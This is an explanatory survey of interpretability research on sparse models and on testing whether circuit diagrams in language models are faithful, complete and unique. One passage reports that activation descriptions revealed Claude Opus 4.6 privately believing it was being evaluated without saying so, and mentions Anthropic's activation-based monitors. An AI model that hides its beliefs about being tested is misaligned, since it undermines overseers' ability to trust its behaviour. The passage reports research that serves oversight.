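Researchers can train a model to be easier to trace from the start, instead of finding features after training. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest circuits that could do simple tasks in Python code. These were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in dense models with a similar pretraining loss.

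One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model's circuit, the opening mark feeds two neurons in the first MLP. One is active for both single and double marks, while the other distinguishes between them. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal in its keys to find the opening mark and the second's in its values to copy the right kind. Information about the mark's position and type therefore travels along separate paths that converge in one head, and a researcher can follow every connection in the weights.

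These sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. A simple circuit in a sparse model also doesn't show that a dense model solves the task the same way. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained additional layers that translate between a sparse and a dense model's activations, but their results were preliminary.

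Ordinary neurons may also be easier to interpret than advocates of learned features assume. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Part of the evidence comes from image models, where architectural improvements made 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. If the hypothesis holds for language models, researchers could trace paths between the original neurons and avoid the errors that a replacement model adds.

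### A change of priorities

Some of the teams that developed these methods no longer have a complete account of a model's mechanisms as their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), towards work that can help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models had grown. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more important to monitor their internal activations.

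Translating activations into text is now a practical alternative for some of this work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

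This kind of description can show what information is present at one point in the model, but not which components wrote it or which later ones use it. An auditor who wants to know whether the model's belief about being evaluated changed the answer, and through which path, still has to intervene on the model.

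## Judging whether a circuit is complete and unique

A published circuit is a claim that certain components and edges produce a behaviour. When Wang and colleagues mapped the IOI circuit, they proposed three tests of such a claim, and researchers still use versions of them. The circuit should perform like the full model (faithfulness), include everything the model uses for the task (completeness) and contain nothing unnecessary (minimality). None of these tests shows that the circuit is the only one that would pass.

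### Faithfulness

To run a circuit $C$ on its own, an investigator ablates everything outside it. Wang and colleagues replaced the outside heads' outputs with averages from sentences with three unrelated names. If $F(C)$ is the circuit's average logit difference and $F(M)$ is the full model's, the faithfulness test measures

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the 26 heads recovered 87% of it.

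Many later studies rescale the score, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, do:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the metric and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on $m$. A score above 1 usually means that the circuit lacks components that work against the answer. For example, removing the two negative name movers from the IOI circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the full model's.

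Averages can also hide failures on some prompts. A circuit with a logit difference of 7 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half has the same average as one that scores 3.5 on every prompt. A reviewer therefore needs the spread across prompts as well as the mean.

### Completeness

Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that run in parallel, and either is enough to produce the answer. Each passes the faithfulness test alone, but a diagram of just one would omit half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues' completeness test detects this by removing the same components from the circuit and from the full model. For every set $K$ of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score

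$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the answer's logit difference is 3.5 whenever at least one sub-circuit works and 0 otherwise, removing $C_1$ gives these results:

| Proposed circuit | Circuit after removal | Full model after removal | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ only | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The IOI circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that a greedy search built one head at a time to maximize the score. The random subsets and whole classes all gave small scores. The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference (coincidentally the same percentage as for faithfulness). One of these sets contains name movers 9.9 and 9.6, induction heads 5.5 and 5.8,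 and previous-token head 2.2. The high scores show that the circuit is incomplete, but the sets don't identify what is missing because they mix several classes.

Wang and colleagues compared this circuit with a smaller one of 13 heads, which had no negative, backup or fuzzy heads. The smaller circuit's faithfulness score was 0.1, comparable to the larger circuit's. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that the smaller circuit was less complete, because the full model then kept much more of its performance than the smaller circuit did. Under the greedy search, however, both circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores. The random and whole-class removals therefore support including the extra heads, but the greedy search shows that even the larger circuit responds very differently from the model to some removals.

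### Minimality

In the parallel example, removing one component of $C_1$ has no effect while $C_2$ still works. A test that removed components one at a time would wrongly suggest that all of them are unnecessary. Wang and colleagues therefore look for a set $K$, chosen separately for each component $v$, that gives a large value of

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

With $K = C_2$, removing any component of $C_1$ destroys the behaviour, so every component passes.

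In the IOI circuit, S-inhibition head 8.10 passes the minimality test comfortably. With the other three S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference is 1.01. Removing 8.10 as well lowers it to 0.24, a change equal to 22% of the full model's logit difference. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely pass. Even after Wang and colleagues chose a favourable set $K$ of other heads to remove, removing either backup head lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the full model's. The test is lenient because the investigator can search for the one situation in which a head matters.

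### How the ablation affects the score

All of these scores depend on what an investigator counts as "outside the circuit". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges in the circuit, with source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes at least one of them. For one set of edges in Pythia 1.4B, switching from edge-level to source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, so a circuit diagram can look faithful because of edges that it doesn't show.

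A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on the values that replace the ablated activations. The paper found its circuits by replacing activations with values from corrupted prompts. Under the same kind of ablation, the circuits in models with at least 160 million parameters recovered 80% or more of the original accuracy. Using zeros instead reduced accuracy almost to chance in the three largest models. Using averages gave intermediate results. A reviewer should therefore be cautious if a paper reports faithfulness only under the ablation method used to find the circuit.

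### Two circuits with few edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested directly whether a task can have several faithful circuits. They used a learned mask to find one circuit, $R$, and then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{size}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{rest}} + \frac{\lambda_3}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

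The first three terms reward a circuit that performs the task, uses few edges and leaves the rest of the model unable to perform it. In the last term, $l_e$ is the learned score of edge $e$ and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, so the penalty grows as the scores of edges in $R$ increase. Each circuit is tested with all other edges set to zero.

In GPT-2 small, the search found two circuits for the IOI task:

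| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of the 2,351 edges in their union. Two random selections of edges, the same sizes as the circuits, would share about 46. Across nine sets of prompts, including tests of grammar and Python docstrings, the overlap ranged from 4.1% to 11.0%.

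The circuits still use many of the same heads and MLPs. Their component overlap was 64.2%, although random selections of the same size would overlap by about 54%, since each circuit includes around 70% of the components. The circuits differ mainly in how they connect the components.

The search is also unstable without the penalty. Two runs that differed only in their random seed produced IOI circuits with an overlap of 18.5%. Across 20 such runs, 20 edges appeared in every circuit and 6,560 appeared in at least one.

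Some of this variety arises because the test is easy to pass. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. When they ran Edge Pruning with a similar task-specific objective, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they required the circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. A stricter test rules out many alternatives, but the remaining circuits still differ considerably.

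An extreme example has only three edges, which connect the embedding to the first MLP, that MLP to the value input of head 10.7, and head 10.7 to the output. This circuit alone chose the right name 86.7% of the time, even though head 10.7 is a negative name mover. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head probably attends about equally to all tokens. It lowers the logits of the names it attends to, and "John" appears twice, so it would lower "John" more than "Mary". If so, the circuit solves the task by counting names, without the S-inhibition heads that the full model relies on.

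Chen and colleagues also cut these edges in the full model. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they cut any one edge, and they conclude that no single edge is indispensable. Cutting any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. When they removed all three from IOI circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. New searches that excluded the edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80% on the normal mixture of name orders. The search succeeded when each circuit had to handle only one name order, but then a circuit can identify the right name from its position alone.

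### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why circuits with little overlap should exist. It rests on three assumptions:

- Components add their outputs to the residual stream without layer normalisation, and removing a component sets its contribution to zero.
- The model's preferred token leads every other token by at least a margin $\gamma$, and running a circuit alone changes each logit by less than $\gamma/2$.
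- Each edge has an approximately linear effect on the output, so the effects of several edges add up.

The proof divides the possible outputs into small bins. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two circuits must fall into the same bin and produce nearly the same output. For two of them to have little overlap as well, the proof requires

$$\frac{\binom{E}{s}}{K} > 1 + V_\tau, \qquad K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^D$$

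$E$ is the number of available edges, $s$ is the number of edges in each circuit, and $K$ is the largest possible number of bins. $B$ is an upper limit on the effect of one edge, $\delta$ is the width of a bin, and $D$ is the number of output values that must match. $V_\tau$ is an upper limit on how many circuits overlap too much with a given one.

This condition can be hard to meet. In the proof, each head or MLP output counts as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges. With 100 bins per value, there are enough circuits to guarantee a match on at most 22 values, such as one logit difference for each of 22 prompts. Requiring low overlap reduces this number further.

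Even when the condition holds, the counting argument only shows that two circuits agree with each other, and they could both be wrong. Their agreement with the full model comes from the second assumption, which requires each circuit to preserve the model's answers. The theorem describes when several faithful circuits would exist, but the searches are better evidence that they exist in GPT-2 small.

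### When the search causes the difference

Two circuits can differ because of arbitrary choices in the search. ACDC, for example, has to test the heads in a layer in some order. Chen and colleagues varied only this order on the IOI task. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one run, only 174 appeared in every run. EAP's circuits changed when Chen and colleagues replaced the names in the prompts.

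*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether such differences reflect different computations. In its main task, the prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to produce the target. The paper varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. Running ACDC on three fresh samples per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

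At first, the circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average, compared with 36.6% for different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable.

If these differences reflected separate mechanisms, the edges found for only one condition should mainly help on that condition. The paper tested this by starting with the edges common to all five conditions and adding those specific to one. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition the added edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others, so the edges helped by a similar amount across conditions. In all five models, the gain on the other conditions was at least 81% of the gain on the edges' own condition.

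The results also show that the edges common to every run can be a poor summary. In Pythia 1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions retained only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. If one run uses a substitute for an edge, the original edge is no longer common to every run, so the 20 edges common to all of Chen and colleagues' runs may understate what their circuits share.

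A control experiment shows that the method can detect real specialisation. The experiment used small transformers trained to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised token after another. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall relied on MLPs. Circuits for different cues overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same cue, and edges specific to one cue gave no benefit on the other.

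The circuits were not fully interchangeable, though. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Its method kept or removed each edge at all token positions together, so it could not detect specialisation by position.

An investigator can test whether two circuits differ because of arbitrary choices in the search by repeating it with a new seed, search order or sample of prompts. The search is the likely cause if the repeated runs produce circuits that differ from each other as much as the original two do, and if each of the original two also works on the other's prompts. Keeping only the edges that appear in most runs then gives a more stable diagram.

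### When different inputs use different mechanisms

A dataset can also mix prompts that the model handles in different ways. Most searches average edge scores over all the prompts, so they return one circuit even if no single prompt uses all of it.

Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing two unrelated tasks. One was addition. In the other, which they call entity binding, a prompt might state that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then ask what box D contains. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits with 5% of the model's edges had these faithfulness scores:

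| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores very well on both tasks because it combines two circuits. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit represents a single mechanism.

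Variants of a single task can cause the same problem. Rai and colleagues changed the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found for each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. On Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

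The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. One-way failures are harder to interpret because one variant may need everything the other needs plus a few more edges, and a circuit limited to 5% of the model may leave those out.

The test is to split the prompts into groups, find a circuit for each group and run each circuit on the other groups. Repeating the search within a group gives a baseline for how much the results vary between searches. An investigator who doesn't know how to group the prompts can use Rai and colleagues' data-driven circuit discovery, which calculates edge scores for each prompt and clusters prompts with similar scores before searching for circuits. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which still need testing. For the IOI task, name order is an obvious grouping to try,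 because Franco and colleagues found partly different signals for the two orders.

### When the model has parallel mechanisms

The remaining possibility is that the model has several mechanisms for the same prompt, as in the example with $C_1$ and $C_2$. To test this, an investigator can remove the edges unique to each circuit from the full model, first separately and then together. If the mechanisms can replace each other, removing either set alone will do little damage, while removing both will do much more. The investigator can then test whether the model normally uses both by inserting signals from another prompt into each route, as He and Wu did.

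Circuits A and B from GPT-2 small don't behave like two independent mechanisms. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46.2%. If B worked independently in the full model, it should still produce the right name. B may depend on the 96 edges it shares with A, or the rest of the damaged model may interfere with it. Running B without the shared edges would help distinguish these explanations.

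Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are active in the normal model, unlike backup heads that take over after an ablation. Running each circuit alone doesn't establish this, because it only shows that the circuit can solve the task when every other edge is zero, a very different situation from normal operation.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit that is stable across searches may still reveal little about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured whether circuits recur across prompts of one task and differ from the circuits for other tasks. The study covered five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions.

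For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10% of units as that prompt's circuit $C_i$. The task circuit $S$ contains the units that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they ablated each task's circuit and recorded the loss of accuracy on all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, and $T$ is the number of tasks, the specificity gap is

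$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{B \ne A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap near zero means other tasks' circuits matter as much for task $A$ as its own circuit does. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

| Units in the circuit | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
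| Heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs recur across prompts, but removing them does similar damage to every task. Neuron circuits are much more specific to a task, but few neurons recur from one prompt to the next. Learned features in Gemma 2 2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

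In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Whole MLPs may do general work that most tasks need, so correctly including them in a circuit could still reveal little about how the model solves a particular task. Removing the IOI neuron circuit left IOI accuracy unchanged, so even circuits made of finer units were not always necessary for the task.

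Changing the scoring method also altered the circuit, and by more than changing the task did. For heads and MLPs, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

These results make it harder to interpret the finding that the circuits for IOI and the coloured-objects task share 78% of their heads in GPT-2 medium. The overlap could reflect a common algorithm or components that most tasks use. A comparison with an unrelated task would help to distinguish these explanations. Li and Subramani point out that reuse isn't necessarily a fault in the circuits, since a model may generalise well because it applies the same operations to many tasks.

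### Whether several circuits defeat the aim of explanation

If many circuits pass the same tests, publishing one of them doesn't show that it is *the* mechanism. Philosophers and statisticians would call this a problem of identifiability. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a clear case from Méloux and colleagues, who checked every candidate explanation for small networks trained on Boolean functions. They found several error-free circuits, several interpretations of each circuit and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew quickly with the size of the network.

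The two 2026 papers on multiple circuits draw different conclusions, although Jingcheng Niu is an author of both. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* treats each circuit as one of many mechanisms that support the task, and recommends a more distributed account of computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats different circuits as samples of the same computation. If so, researchers can explain the algorithm even if they can't say which edges are essential.

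Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that looking for a single mechanism is a mistake, because a model's output comes from coalitions of parallel mechanisms. Several coalitions can each be enough for a task, and no particular one is indispensable. Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group. The jury eventually gives one verdict, but no juror understood the whole case, and other jurors could have done the same work.

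On this account, a description that lists several pathways can be more accurate than one that selects a single pathway. Queloz and Beckmann still consider internal explanations useful. For example, a doctor who consults a model about an unusual case needs to know whether sound reasoning or a superficial cue produced the diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann think trust should depend on whether the model reliably uses sound mechanisms and whether those mechanisms control the output.

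That standard requires more than a list of faithful circuits. A circuit that works alone might not influence the answer in the full model, and this may be true of some circuits that a search finds under zero ablation. Evidence that two routes affect the same answer, as the separate paths for the size and last digit of a sum do, supports Queloz and Beckmann's view much better than low overlap between search results does.

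How much the ambiguity matters also depends on what the explanation is for. A single faithful circuit may be enough to show one way a model's components can solve a task. But someone who wants to disable a behaviour, or predict how damage to the model would affect it, needs to know about every pathway that could produce it.

### Reading a published circuit diagram

These checks help to establish what a diagram supports:

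1. **Edges:** When the researchers ran the circuit, did they keep only the edges in the diagram or every edge from the selected components?
2. **Ablation:** What replaced the missing activations, and does the circuit still work with a different replacement?
3. **Metric:** Did the circuit reproduce the model's full output distribution or only choose between two answers? How did it do on individual prompts?
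4. **Completeness:** Did the researchers remove parts of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model, and did they search for removals that give different results?
5. **Stability:** How many edges appear in most runs when the seed, testing order, prompts or scoring method changes?
6. **Inputs:** Does the circuit work on each type of prompt separately, or only on average?
7. **Specificity:** Does ablating the circuit harm this task more than unrelated ones?
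8. **Use:** Did changing the signal along the proposed path change the full model's answer as the diagram predicts?
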